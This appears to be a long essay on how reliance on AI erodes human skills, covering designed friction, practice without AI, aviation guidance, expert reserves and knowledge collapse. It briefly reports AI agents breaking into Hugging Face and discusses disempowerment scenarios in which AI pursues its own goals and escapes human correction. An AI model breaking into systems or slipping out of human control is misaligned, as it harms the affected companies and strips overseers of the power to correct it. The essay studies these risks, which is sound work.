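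Students also have to realise that they need the mode. Beginners who think they understand a repair because they have read it see no reason to ask for hints. Autor and Manyika observe that experts tend to use chatbots to test and develop ideas, while novices often treat them as oracles. If they are right, novices need the most help with checking but are the least likely to ask for it.

### Why friction is rarely the default

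A company could solve this problem by making friction the default, but it has little commercial reason to. A student who gets a question when she wanted an answer can open a competitor's chatbot in seconds. The company loses her immediately, while the skill that friction helps a student keep shows its benefit years later and earns the company nothing. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers evaluate agents largely by speed, accuracy and completed tasks, along with signals such as users' disapproval. An agent that makes its users think scores poorly on speed and user approval.

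Employers don't necessarily want friction either. A company that has told its engineers to double their output is unlikely to pay for a tool that makes them pause. Like a firm that trains juniors, it also risks losing the engineers whose skills it preserved to a competitor. Schools and universities are an exception because they are paying for learning, which may explain why Anthropic offered its learning mode to universities first.

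Companies add friction when its absence would cause a visible loss. Coding agents ask permission before risky actions partly because a customer whose database disappears will blame the company that sold the agent. Customers don't complain to the company when their debugging skills fade over three years. So without pressure from buyers or regulators, companies will probably add more friction to prevent accidents than to preserve skills. If a rule applied to every company, none would have to fear losing customers to a rival with less friction. But the rule would have to specify which friction works, and the trials don't yet justify a choice.

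The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy mentions research presented by Renee Gosline which found that well-placed friction improved outcomes with little loss of efficiency. This weakens the commercial case against friction. Placement matters because the same question can be useful on one task and a waste of time on the next.

### One hundred reports

Suppose an analyst at a bank has seven hours to review 100 AI-written reports on businesses that want loans. Five contain a serious error, such as counting the same income twice. A thorough check against the accounts takes 15 minutes and finds 80% of such errors. She has about four minutes per report, and a read of that length finds only 20%.

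The bank adds friction by requiring her to write a sentence explaining why the figures are sound before she approves each report. She thinks about the figures in the first few reports. But the figures are sound in 95 of the 100 reports, so thinking about them rarely turns up an error, and by the twelfth report she is pasting in "Figures consistent with accounts." She still finds about one of the five errors. The bank now has 100 written assurances, which may make it more confident. Fully checking every report would take 25 hours, which illustrates Autor and Manyika's point that checking everything can cancel the time AI saves.

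Now suppose the bank requires her to check 20 reports fully and lets her skim the other 80 in 90 seconds each. Skimming finds 10% of the errors in those reports, and the total time is the same seven hours. If the bank picks the 20 at random, they will contain one error on average, and she will find about 1.2 errors in total, hardly better than before. Suppose it instead picks 15 that look risky and five at random. If the 15 contain three of the errors, she will find about 2.7 in total.

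She is also less likely to respond to the friction by reflex, because one in five of the risky-looking reports contains an error, and she has time to check them. Much of the gain comes from moving her time to the reports where it is most useful, and the compulsory check makes sure she spends it there.

The result depends on how the bank chooses the reports. An AI's confidence is a poor guide if the AI is confidently wrong. In the 2021 experiment, people who saw a note when the AI was unsure did no better than those who saw only an explanation, though the note didn't require them to do anything. A large loan, figures that don't match the accounts or a disagreement between two AI systems might be better signs. The analyst may also conclude that the unselected reports are safe, which is why the bank needs the five random ones. Checking them would turn up an error only about once every ten or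 eleven working days, so the bank would need months of results to learn how many errors the other signs miss.

Real reviewers may behave differently from this analyst, and the trials haven't compared the two policies. But *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. Buçinca and colleagues propose using the strongest forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, which could mean that reviewers are responding by reflex. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff instead of helping them.

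### Whether friction is paternalistic

A measure is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's choices for her own good without her agreement. The bank's checks aren't mainly paternalistic, because they protect the bank and its customers. The same is true of a rule that makes the programmer test a change to the payment service. Schools have wide authority to make children practise. The charge of paternalism is strongest when a company slows down an adult who is using AI for her own purposes.

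Suppose the programmer, at home, asks her assistant for a formula to split a holiday bill, and it asks how she would approach the problem. She knows she could work it out and has decided not to. The assistant has slowed her down and treated her like a pupil. It has also favored its maker's opinion over hers about which abilities she should keep. Someone who needs help with a letter because of dyslexia, or who is writing in a second language, would also face more of these questions than most people.

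A user barely consents to friction by clicking "accept" on terms of service she hasn't read. Her consent means more if she asks for the friction herself, for example by telling the assistant in January not to write her code on Fridays. But on a busy Friday in March, she may want to cancel that instruction. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes the work of Michael Schrage, who borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that a person contains competing interests. In Schrage's example, a finance chief's strategic self wants to question assumptions, while the exhausted midnight self wants 17 decisions off the list. Schrage suggests holding a proposed decision and its reasoning for review before anyone acts on it.

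He doesn't claim that the choice a person makes at midnight is always wrong. By then they may know something they didn't know in January, such as that a child is ill. So an arrangement like this needs to let them override it, perhaps after a short delay. Consent given in advance answers the objection well, but only for people who ask for friction, and they are the same people who would switch on a study mode.

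Friction that is on by default reaches more people than friction they have to turn on. Its defenders can point out that no default is neutral, since an assistant that always answers instantly also shapes users' habits without their having chosen it. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the absence of friction as natural. But if people leave the friction on only because they haven't noticed the setting, it depends on their inattention, which is an odd way to protect their judgement. If they notice it and find it annoying, most will turn it off. The default is easiest to justify when the interface makes it visible, explains its purpose and lets people remove it with one click, though it will then reach fewer people.

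*AI Watchdog* illustrates the danger of hidden friction. Its plain warning changed people's behavior, but they did not report being more aware of manipulation. The paper points out that such a monitor adds a second layer of persuasion, which a company with other motives could use to steer people, and it calls for independent audits.

Developers have begun to state policies on this. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when someone asks whether to leave a partner, ChatGPT should help them think it through rather than give a verdict. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should behave, sets a more general standard, which is that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude should simply provide it. That changes if the person has said they want to improve,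 or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

This standard partly answers the charge of paternalism, because it appeals to the user's values rather than the company's. It gives the right result for the holiday bill. The junior colleague's case is harder because he wants both to have the refund fixed by noon and to become a good programmer, and on reflection he would endorse both. Claude would have to guess which matters more today. It could instead take a few seconds to ask him and let him choose, but if it asked every time, he would soon answer without thinking.

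He might also hand over 300 repairs in a year, each a sensible choice on a busy day, and then be dismayed that he had never done one himself. A standard applied to one conversation at a time would miss this. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Anthropic has released a reflection feature that helps people see what they used Claude for and how it shaped what they did. A record like that could show him how many repairs he had handed over, if he looked at it.

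Relying on AI can change how a person judges that reliance. After ten years of delegating, a user might sincerely endorse his dependence because he can no longer imagine working any other way. Claude couldn't then tell whether he had thought it through or was endorsing it out of habit. His answer would be more trustworthy if Claude asked early, while he still remembers what it is like to solve a problem alone. The company could have Claude ask him what he wants to stay good at, act on his answer, and ask again every few months.

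## Regular practice without AI

Suppose the programmer did tell her assistant in January not to write her code on Fridays. On the first Friday, she corrects some wording on the help page and renames a few variables by hand. On the second, she takes a fault the agent repaired last month, puts it back into a test copy of the payment service, and gives herself an hour to find the cause before reading the agent's repair. She works without AI on both days, but only the second gives her practice at diagnosing faults, the skill she lacked on the morning the agent was offline.

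### What makes practice effective

The psychologist Anders Ericsson used the term *deliberate practice* for training designed to improve performance. The learner works towards a specific goal, gets feedback on each attempt, and chooses tasks just beyond her current ability. Ericsson distinguished this from simply doing a job, in which people tend to reach an acceptable level and stay there.

The second Friday meets all three conditions. The programmer has an hour to find the cause of one fault, the agent's repair shows her whether she was right, and she can pick a harder fault next time. If she had instead done that day's work with the agent off, most of it might have been easy, and she might have waited weeks to learn whether her code was sound.

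The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that this difference matters. If AI caused the fall in the doctors' detection rate, doing nearly half of their examinations without AI didn't prevent it. Lack of feedback could be one reason, since a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out.

*Improving Airline Pilots’ Visual Scanning and Manual Flight Performance*, a small simulator trial, supports the emphasis on feedback. Fourteen pilots flew an approach by hand, then returned about ten months later for a short training programme and a similar approach. Seven got feedback on how they had flown and where they had looked the first time, along with an eye-tracking video of one of the most accurate pilots. The other seven got general guidelines on monitoring the instruments. The pilots with individual feedback flew better afterwards, but the result is tentative because the groups were small,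 and the video may have helped as much as the feedback.

Ericsson's theory is about improving a skill, and keeping one may take less. The programmer might only need to repeat now and then the kind of repair she mastered years ago. Researchers also dispute how much of the difference in people's performance deliberate practice explains. A 2014 meta-analysis by Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald found that it explained far less in professions than in music or games.

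### What regulators ask of airlines

Aviation has tried for longer than most industries to keep experts in practice as machines take over their work. Ordinary flights give pilots little chance to practice flying by hand. Pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for an average of less than five minutes per flight, according to RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory from an aviation safety group for the Americas.

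In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommended that pilots turn off the autopilot more often when their workload was low, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2013). In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the FAA asks airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit, including the whole departure and arrival at least periodically, and potentially an entire flight. The captain should decide case by case, considering the weather, the traffic, the time of day and the crew's experience. Pilots should also practise with different combinations of aids, for example with the autopilot off but the automatic throttle on.

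The FAA advises airlines against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats most of this advice and warns that many of the exercises pilots must fly by hand are familiar and repetitive, so they may not measure a pilot's true skill. Airlines should therefore add unexpected scenarios, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic throttle or guidance from air traffic control. The FAA counts problem solving and decision making as part of manual flying, and says accident and incident reports link errors in abnormal situations to weak cognitive skills. This fits the simulator study by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots steered well but navigated badly.

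This guidance isn't binding, although separate regulations require airlines to train pilots in particular manoeuvres, such as stall recovery. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious about practice on commercial flights. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), which is also advisory, it asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise and to monitor recorded flight data for any loss of precision. European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except at take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

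There is little direct evidence that the guidance works. Testing it would require knowing which airlines follow it, and for years the FAA didn't know. PBS's *Report government not ensuring airline pilots skills are sharp* describes a government audit that found the agency hadn't checked whether airlines were following its earlier recommendation or whether pilots were flying by hand more often. The FAA's 2020 notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* announced a plan to survey airlines about their response to the 2017 guidance.

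A later survey, Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), suggests that many pilots still get little practice. It covered training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines. Thirty per cent admitted they knew little about how well their pilots flew by hand. Respondents said that many airlines discourage or prohibit manual flying on commercial flights, and that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones. Pilots also avoid manual flying because they fear flight data monitoring will flag their deviations. The monitoring that EASA wants as a safeguard for practice may therefore also discourage it.

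The guidance assumes that recent practice matters, and the evidence for that is better. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a simulated instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. But the study compared pilots who already had different jobs, so it doesn't show how much extra practice would help the long-haul pilots. It also measured fine control of the aircraft, so it is weak evidence about navigation or diagnosing faults.

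The guidance also depends on captains recognising when they and their crews need practice. In a 2008 simulator study by Gillen, pilots overrated their manual flying, which fell below the standard for certification.

### Navigating by the stars

A backup skill can be worth keeping even if people almost never use it. To find a ship's position by celestial navigation, an officer measures the height of several stars above the horizon with a sextant, notes the exact time and does a calculation using printed tables. In *Human Agency in the Age of AI*, a policy paper from the Institute for Sustainable Development, Jordan (2026) reports that the US Navy found its officers were losing this ability as satellite navigation became universal. Naval academies brought the training back in 2015.

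A sextant gives a much less precise position than satellites do, but it still works when an enemy jams the satellite signal. A backup is most useful when it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the main system. If the programmer's only backup is a second company's coding agent, she can cope with an outage at the first company, but not with the loss of her internet connection or a fault that both agents misdiagnose.

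An officer who learns to use a sextant but never uses one at sea may still lose the skill. The Navy's decision shows that it valued having a backup, but Jordan doesn't report how well officers have retained the skill since 2015, so it's unclear whether the backup would work.

### How often to practise

A simple model shows what a practice schedule depends on. Suppose that without practice a person loses half of a skill in h months. If S₀ is her level just after practising, her level t months later is:

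S(t) = S₀ · 2^(−t/h)

To stay above a chosen fraction f of S₀, she has to practise again within h · log₂(1/f) months. If f is 80%, that is about a third of h. The table uses two invented values of h.

| Lowest acceptable level | Practice due if h is 12 months | Practice due if h is 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | every 6.2 months | every 3.1 months |
| 80% | every 3.9 months | every 1.9 months |
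| 90% | every 1.8 months | every 0.9 months |

Halving h doubles the number of sessions, and raising the floor from 80% to 90% roughly doubles it too. An employer therefore has to estimate how fast the skill fades and decide how good a backup must be.

*Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) applies the same model to airline pilots. Leonidov assumes that cognitive flying skills halve in four months and calculates that pilots need practice about every 1.3 months to stay above 80%. Elsewhere he puts the loss at about 30% in four months, which would allow 2.5 months between sessions. He attributes the 30% figure to Casner and colleagues, but they tested each pilot's skills in only one period and so couldn't have measured a rate of decline.

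Leonidov's programme schedules basic simulator sessions every three months. His model predicts that cognitive skills will be at 59% by then, so he relies on classroom exercises and manual flying on ordinary flights to make up the difference. He acknowledges that nobody has tested the programme.

Real decay is less regular than this. The parts of a skill fade at different rates, so the programmer may still read a log easily but forget the order in which to restart the services. Her daily reviewing slows the decline. A practice session may restore only part of what she lost, or it may make the skill last longer, so she can wait longer before the next one. Her knowledge of the payment service can also go out of date in a day if the agent rewrites the code.

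An employer could try to measure h, but a short test gives a very rough estimate. Suppose the programmer finds all 20 faults in a test after training and 17 in a similar test three months later. According to the model, she should practise every 4.1 months to stay above 80%. That interval would be 3 months if she had found 16 faults and more than 6 months if she had found 18. A difference of one fault could easily be luck, which is a good reason to share the FAA's suspicion of fixed quotas. A company still has to start with some interval, but it should expect to change it after several tests.

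### Proposals for AI work

Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who oversee AI should regularly do the underlying task without it. They also suggest rotating staff between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which would give people a rest from approving an agent's work. *Flying the Needles* similarly recommends that pilots switch more often between long-haul and short-haul flights.

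Rotation provides realistic work, but it doesn't guarantee feedback or suitable difficulty. It also has to continue when deadlines are tight. An engineer told to double her output will probably give up her Fridays without AI first, so Mitchell and colleagues want employers to remove productivity targets that discourage careful oversight.

Employers can plant errors to test whether reviewers still notice problems during ordinary work, but they must remove any that reviewers approve before customers are affected. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. The right response depends on why the reviewer missed it. If a programmer finds eight of ten faults in a separate unaided test but only three of ten in her daily reviews, retraining would probably achieve little, and she needs a reason to look more carefully. If she finds three of ten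 in both, she needs to practise finding them.

Planted errors can also serve as practice if the reviewer learns the result immediately. They make checking more rewarding, too. If checking 500 changes takes 5,000 minutes and only one change has an error, planting errors in four others cuts the checking time per error to 1,000 minutes. But if the planted errors all look alike, the reviewer may learn to recognise them instead of the agent's real errors. Reusing errors the agent has made would reduce this problem. Finding a planted error also doesn't test whether she could repair it.

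Exams without AI could test whether professionals can reason unaided. Jordan wants doctors to demonstrate diagnostic reasoning without AI when they renew their certification, and wants the exam for new lawyers to test reasoning that they can't delegate. Intelligence analysts and military officers would spend a substantial part of their training working without AI. He calls this the "Pilot-Hours Principle", although it requires people to show competence, not complete a set number of hours.

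An exam every few years may do little to maintain skills between exams. If a doctor's skill halves in 12 months and she practises only just before an exam every two years, the model predicts that she will have 25% of her skill left when she starts preparing again. She could also practise only what the exam tests, as pilots can when they are tested on familiar manoeuvres.

Neither Mitchell and colleagues nor Jordan reports a trial in which people who practised without AI kept more of their skill than people who didn't. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish colonoscopy study, told Scientific American in 2026 that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". The case for regular practice is therefore a reasonable inference from how skills fade and how people learn, but nobody yet knows how much practice is enough, or whether an hour of practice on old faults prepares someone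 for a real emergency.

### Who should keep which skill

The information scientist Kevin Crowston told Scientific American that awareness of deskilling might lead people to reflect on which skills they want to keep and which they are willing to outsource. People can make that choice individually about mental arithmetic. But if every programmer at a company gives up debugging, even for good reasons, nobody there can repair the payment service.

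Everyone needs the capacities that make their choices their own, such as reconsidering goals and judging whom to trust, because no expert can exercise them on another person's behalf. But nobody has time to stay competent at every occupational skill, such as debugging, colonoscopy and celestial navigation, so each skill must be maintained either by the whole profession that uses it or by a small reserve of experts.

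Training a small reserve of specialists takes less working time than having everyone practise. If a company's 100 programmers each practise without AI for one day a month, they use 1,200 working days a year, the equivalent of more than five full-time jobs. Ten specialists who each practise for two days a month use 240 days, or about one job, and should be better at repairs because each of them practises more.

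But a reserve of ten specialists can't repair 30 services at once. If the company that supplies the agent has an outage, all its customers need their experts at the same time, so a reserve that several companies share would have too few people. Each resignation also weakens a small reserve more than a large one. And the other 90 programmers still have to review the agent's work every day, which requires some of the same skills.

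How many people need to keep a skill also depends on how soon someone must take over. A ship that loses satellite navigation in the open ocean can usually wait while one trained officer works out its position, so few people aboard need the skill. When an autopilot disconnects, the people in the cockpit must be able to fly the plane, because an expert on the ground can't get there in time.

A reserve also concentrates power. Suppose only 12 people at a tax authority can tell whether its AI has assessed someone's tax correctly. Courts and taxpayers then have to trust those 12, and whoever appoints them gains influence over every dispute. If thousands of independent accountants keep the skill, a dishonest official would have to silence many more people. A profession can also abuse its position by limiting who may join, but its members don't all answer to the same employer.

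Jordan combines these approaches in a policy he calls *intellectual protectionism*. It would preserve human cognitive capacity and agency wherever an AI failure could be catastrophic, irreversible or constitutionally significant. He divides work into three tiers by the consequences of failure. For the first, which includes nuclear command, biological threat assessment and managing risks to the whole financial system, he would require parallel systems run by people and regular drills with the AI off. The second covers work where failures are serious but society can recover from them, such as medicine and intelligence analysis. For the third, where replacing people is broadly harmless, he asks only for monitoring.

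Jordan's main argument is an analogy with American manufacturing. From the 1970s, US companies moved production abroad and expected to keep the design and engineering at home. He says they lost practical knowledge that nobody had written down, and their engineering suffered. The United States later committed $52.7 billion to rebuilding its semiconductor industry. Jordan concludes that preserving an ability is far cheaper than restoring it, but he doesn't estimate what preserving it would have cost. The American companies could relearn from people in Taiwan and South Korea, who still had the knowledge. If AI does a job everywhere, there may be nobody left to relearn it from, which strengthens his case for a reserve.

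One objection to this "protectionism" is that AI-free exams, like tariffs, could protect producers partly at their customers' expense. Lawyers might support such an exam because it preserves good judgement or because it keeps out competitors who rely on AI. Sorting work by consequences is sensible, but the tiers don't always match what is at stake for one person. For example, a health service can recover from missing a cancer that may kill the patient.

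### What practice costs patients and clients

If AI improves a doctor's work, a doctor who switches it off to practise gives worse care to the patients she treats without it. Suppose she does 100 of her 1,000 colonoscopies a year without AI. If AI adds 8 percentage points to her detection rate, as in the randomised trials, she will find adenomas in about eight fewer patients a year.

Practising without AI can make up for the harm it does to some patients by helping others when the AI is unavailable. If practice prevented the whole 6-percentage-point fall in adenoma detection that the Polish study found, a doctor would have to do about 133 colonoscopies without AI, beyond those done for practice, to find adenomas in eight more patients. A clinic whose system rarely fails might never need that many. This calculation leaves out growths that the AI misses and a practised doctor notices, which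 could change the result. It also assumes that AI caused the Polish fall, which is uncertain. But it shows that practising on patients can do more harm than good even if it preserves the skill.

Doctors can avoid most of this drawback by practising on recordings of colonoscopies in which the adenomas are already known. They would also learn immediately what they had missed, which rarely happens with real patients. The programmer's restored faults work in the same way. Simulated practice has limits, though. Sunjoo Advani, who presented the airline survey that Halldale reports, argues that simulators are forgiving and that real flights add fatigue, unpredictable traffic and surprise. He thinks pilots need those flights to build confidence.

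Some professionals can practise on real work by doing it themselves before they consult the AI. A radiologist could read a scan and record her findings before she sees the AI's, as in one of the friction designs, then correct her report before it goes to the patient's doctor. The patient waits a few minutes longer but still benefits from both readings. This doesn't work in an emergency, or when the first decision is irreversible. It can also add to the client's bill. A lawyer who drafts a contract unaided and then has an AI check it spends more hours on it, and the client may reasonably object to paying for them.

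People who have to practise on real cases without AI can choose the ones where a mistake would do the least harm, as the FAA asks captains to do when they decide whether to fly by hand. They can also ask the patient or client for permission. Hospitals already let trainees treat patients under supervision, partly because future patients will need trained doctors. That argument also applies to experts keeping up a skill, as long as future patients will need that skill. It no longer holds if AI becomes so reliable that nobody ever has to take over, because today's patients would then be accepting worse care to preserve a skill that will never help anyone.

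## Whether retained skills protect people

Practicing without AI takes effort now and is worthwhile only if the skill later helps someone. There are four arguments that it will. Skilled people can step in when AI fails, notice mistakes it would miss, keep institutions dependent on human work, and add to the knowledge that everyone shares. In all four, skill is a means to something else, so any of them could fail if the facts about AI change.

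### Stepping in when AI fails

The simplest argument has three premises:

- AI systems will sometimes fail in ways that do great harm.
- Skilled people can prevent some of that harm when nothing else would.
- Preventing it is worth more than the skill costs to keep.

If all three are true, an organisation should keep the skill. People still have to respond to serious failures, as they did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list an agent's possible failures in advance, because developers build agents to work out their own steps. They also cite research showing that people need solid knowledge of a field to take over when automation fails.

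Whether a particular skill is worth its cost is harder to settle, but a break-even rule gives a rough answer. Keep the skill if:

p × ΔL > C

Here p is the yearly chance of a failure that requires a skilled person to take over, ΔL is the loss that person would prevent, and C is the yearly cost of keeping the skill.

Suppose a payments company spends $800,000 a year on a team that practises running its service without AI. If the AI failed, the company would lose $90 million without the team and $30 million with it, so the team would reduce the loss (ΔL) by $60 million. The practice pays for itself if the annual probability of failure (p) exceeds 0.8/60, or about 1.3%, which is one failure every 75 years.

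ΔL measures the difference the team makes, which can be small even in a disaster. If a second supplier's agent could restore the service just as quickly, ΔL would be close to zero. If the team were so out of practice that it succeeded only half the time, ΔL would fall to $30 million and p would have to exceed 2.7%.

The rule treats a loss of $60 million every 75 years as no worse than an $800,000 bill every year. That is reasonable for a company that could survive the loss, but not for one that would go bankrupt. It is even less reasonable for a water company whose failure could poison a town, because no later saving would make up for the deaths. When the harm is irreversible, it makes sense to pay more than the rule allows, as people do when they insure their homes.

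The rule also treats each company separately. If 50 payments companies use the same agent, one fault could stop them all at once. Customers would have no competitor to switch to, so the public could lose much more than 50 times what it loses when one company fails alone. Each company counts only its own losses, so as a group they will probably keep too few skilled people.

Finally, nobody knows p. A company whose AI has run for 20 years without a major failure can't conclude that p is below 1.3%, because even if p were 10%, it would have a 12% chance of such a record. To rule out a p of 1.3% or more with 95% confidence, it would need about 225 years without a failure. Pooling records across companies works only if their failures are independent and the system stays the same, and AI systems change every few months.

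A company that is unsure of p should average the values it considers possible, weighted by their probability. The result may differ a lot from the most likely value. If the company sees a 90% chance that p is 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is 10%, the average is 1.45%, just enough to justify the practice. The company also has a reason to err on the side of keeping the team, because it can disband the team in a month if p turns out to be low, but rebuilding it could take years.

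### Noticing what AI misses

Skilled people might also be useful when nothing has visibly failed:

- Two judges make better decisions together if they make different mistakes.
- Skilled people make different mistakes from AI.
- People who rely on an AI's answers come to share its mistakes.

It would follow that people should keep their skill and use it to form their own judgements. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10 of 100 faults and a programmer, working alone, misses 30. If her mistakes are independent of the AI's, she will catch about seven of the ten it misses. If her 30 misses include all ten of the AI's, her review adds nothing, although she is equally accurate in both cases.

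Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) used a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* to study how AI advice affects these differences. With advice, individuals became more accurate, but their answers grew more alike and they lost some of their "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know and the AI does not. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it. Personalising the advice helped both individuals and groups.

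This supports the claim that people adopt an AI's mistakes while taking its advice. It doesn't show that they forget what they knew, so the remedy may be to have them answer before they see the AI's answer.

*Beyond AI advice* examines a procedure in which a person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by combining judgements that people had already made without AI, using ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. In the usual arrangement, one person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The procedure beat this arrangement in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

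The procedure relies on people who can solve the problem unaided. It amounts to a majority vote between two people and an AI. If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, its accuracy is:

A = h² + 2h(1 − h)a

This is better than the AI alone only while a is below h²/[h² + (1 − h)²].

| Accuracy of each person | The vote beats the AI alone until the AI's accuracy reaches |
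|---|---|
| 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

So if people's accuracy falls from 80% to 70% through lack of practice, they stop improving on an AI once it is right 84% of the time, rather than 94%.

These thresholds are probably too generous, because people and AI tend to find the same cases hard. In the ten datasets, when the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person sided with the first only 47% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was right about 12 percentage points less often than people who had seen the AI's advice. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. The procedure should suit an organisation that wants the best average accuracy more than one that mainly fears the AI's mistakes.

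A vote also gives a confident expert and a guesser equal weight. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior reports tests of a method that takes confidence into account. Adding people to teams of machines made the teams more accurate at recognising objects, even when the machines were better on average. It also made them more accurate at predicting the results of neuroscience experiments, but only when the method used confidence ratings. People therefore need to know when they are likely to be right, and using AI seems to make that harder.

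Medicine offers some further support. Analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a simulation based on more than 2,100 written cases, in which mixed groups of clinicians and AI models did best, especially on open-ended questions. How long this advantage lasts depends on how quickly AI improves and whether clinicians keep up their skills.

### Being needed

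People whose work is needed have a way to make others listen to them. This suggests a political argument:

- Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation.
- AI that can do the work reduces this dependence.
- People who keep their skills keep institutions dependent on them.

Keeping skills protects people's influence. The worry behind this comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Suppose a government orders its tax authority to pursue the opposition's donors. If it needs thousands of officials to do this, many may refuse, and the government has to bargain with them or give up. Their refusal would change nothing if an AI assessed and collected the tax.

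Having a job doesn't guarantee influence either. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first with teams of people and AI, and only later with AI working alone. If these teams win because they are efficient, but the people on them mostly pass on what the AI produces, important work could drift away from human values even while many people still have jobs.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, institutions would continue to need people. Even if progress continues, the argument has a weak premise, because being able to do a job doesn't make anyone need you to do it. An accountant who can prepare a tax return unaided for £400 has little leverage over a client whose AI does it equally well for £4. Clients would still use the AI even if every accountant kept this skill.

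*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that pursue their own goals. In its model, the AI's gains from trading with people fall to zero as it stops depending on them, and an AI that wants land and energy for itself could leave people worse off than before. The paper concludes that laws could protect people if those laws remained binding after people lost their leverage.

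Some writers think political rights will be enough to protect people. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses corporations built around AI agents, replies to the fear of disempowerment that people will retain the power to vote and regulate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the objectives and the rules. But it warns that people could keep formal authority after losing real influence. A parliament may have the right to switch off an AI tax system but be unable to do so if nobody can assess tax without it.

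Skill can therefore protect influence by making refusal possible. A tax authority whose staff can work without the AI can reject its supplier's terms or obey a court that rules the system unlawful. A reserve of experts might be enough for this, but it would strengthen the authority against its supplier much more than it would strengthen citizens against the authority.

Citizens also need to be able to tell whether an AI system is serving them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models populations of AI systems that depend on people to restore them after failures. This dependence favours systems that benefit people only if people are more likely to restore those systems than others, which requires institutions that can evaluate how AI behaves. On this account, the ability to judge AI's work protects people more than the ability to do it.

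### Adding to shared knowledge

When the programmer finds out why the shop refunds people twice, she fixes her own shop. If she posts the explanation on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, thousands of others may use it, but she gains very little. Shared knowledge is a *public good*, something that benefits people whether or not they helped to produce it. The argument runs:

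- People produce shared knowledge largely as a by-product of solving their own problems.
- Most of the benefit goes to others, so people produce too little of it.
- AI that solves their problems gives them even less reason to produce it.

Society should therefore encourage people to learn and share more than they would choose to.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) turns this argument into a mathematical model. In the model, people need both general and context-specific knowledge to make good decisions. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone, while context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, is useful only in that case and only to someone who also has general knowledge. People produce both kinds through the same effort. AI supplies only context-specific knowledge, so people with better AI make less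 effort and add less to general knowledge.

General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If X is the current stock, measured by how precisely the community can estimate the truth, the next period's stock X′ is given by:

1/X′ = 1/(X + kE) + Σ²

E is everyone's combined effort, k is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods. More knowledge also makes effort more rewarding, because someone who understands diseases learns more from examining a patient. A fall in knowledge can therefore reduce effort, which reduces knowledge further.

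Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly effort responds to its reward. In the model, the critical value is 4. Suppose general knowledge has almost disappeared and then halves again. The effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter of its previous level. With an elasticity of 2, the effort people choose falls only to half, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

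Below 4, better AI lowers the long-run stock of knowledge but doesn't destroy it. Above 4, a community keeps most of its knowledge if it starts above a tipping point and loses all of it if it starts below. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy every community loses all its knowledge, however much it started with.

An elasticity of 4 is high: if the reward for effort fell by 10%, people would make about a third less effort. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the real value, and Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider it the model's central unknown. They expect it to vary, because licences, liability and reputation keep doctors and engineers learning even when a machine answers well.

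Some evidence suggests that people share less. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. But programmers may have moved their reasoning to private chats and company documents, and some of what they learn there could still reach others.

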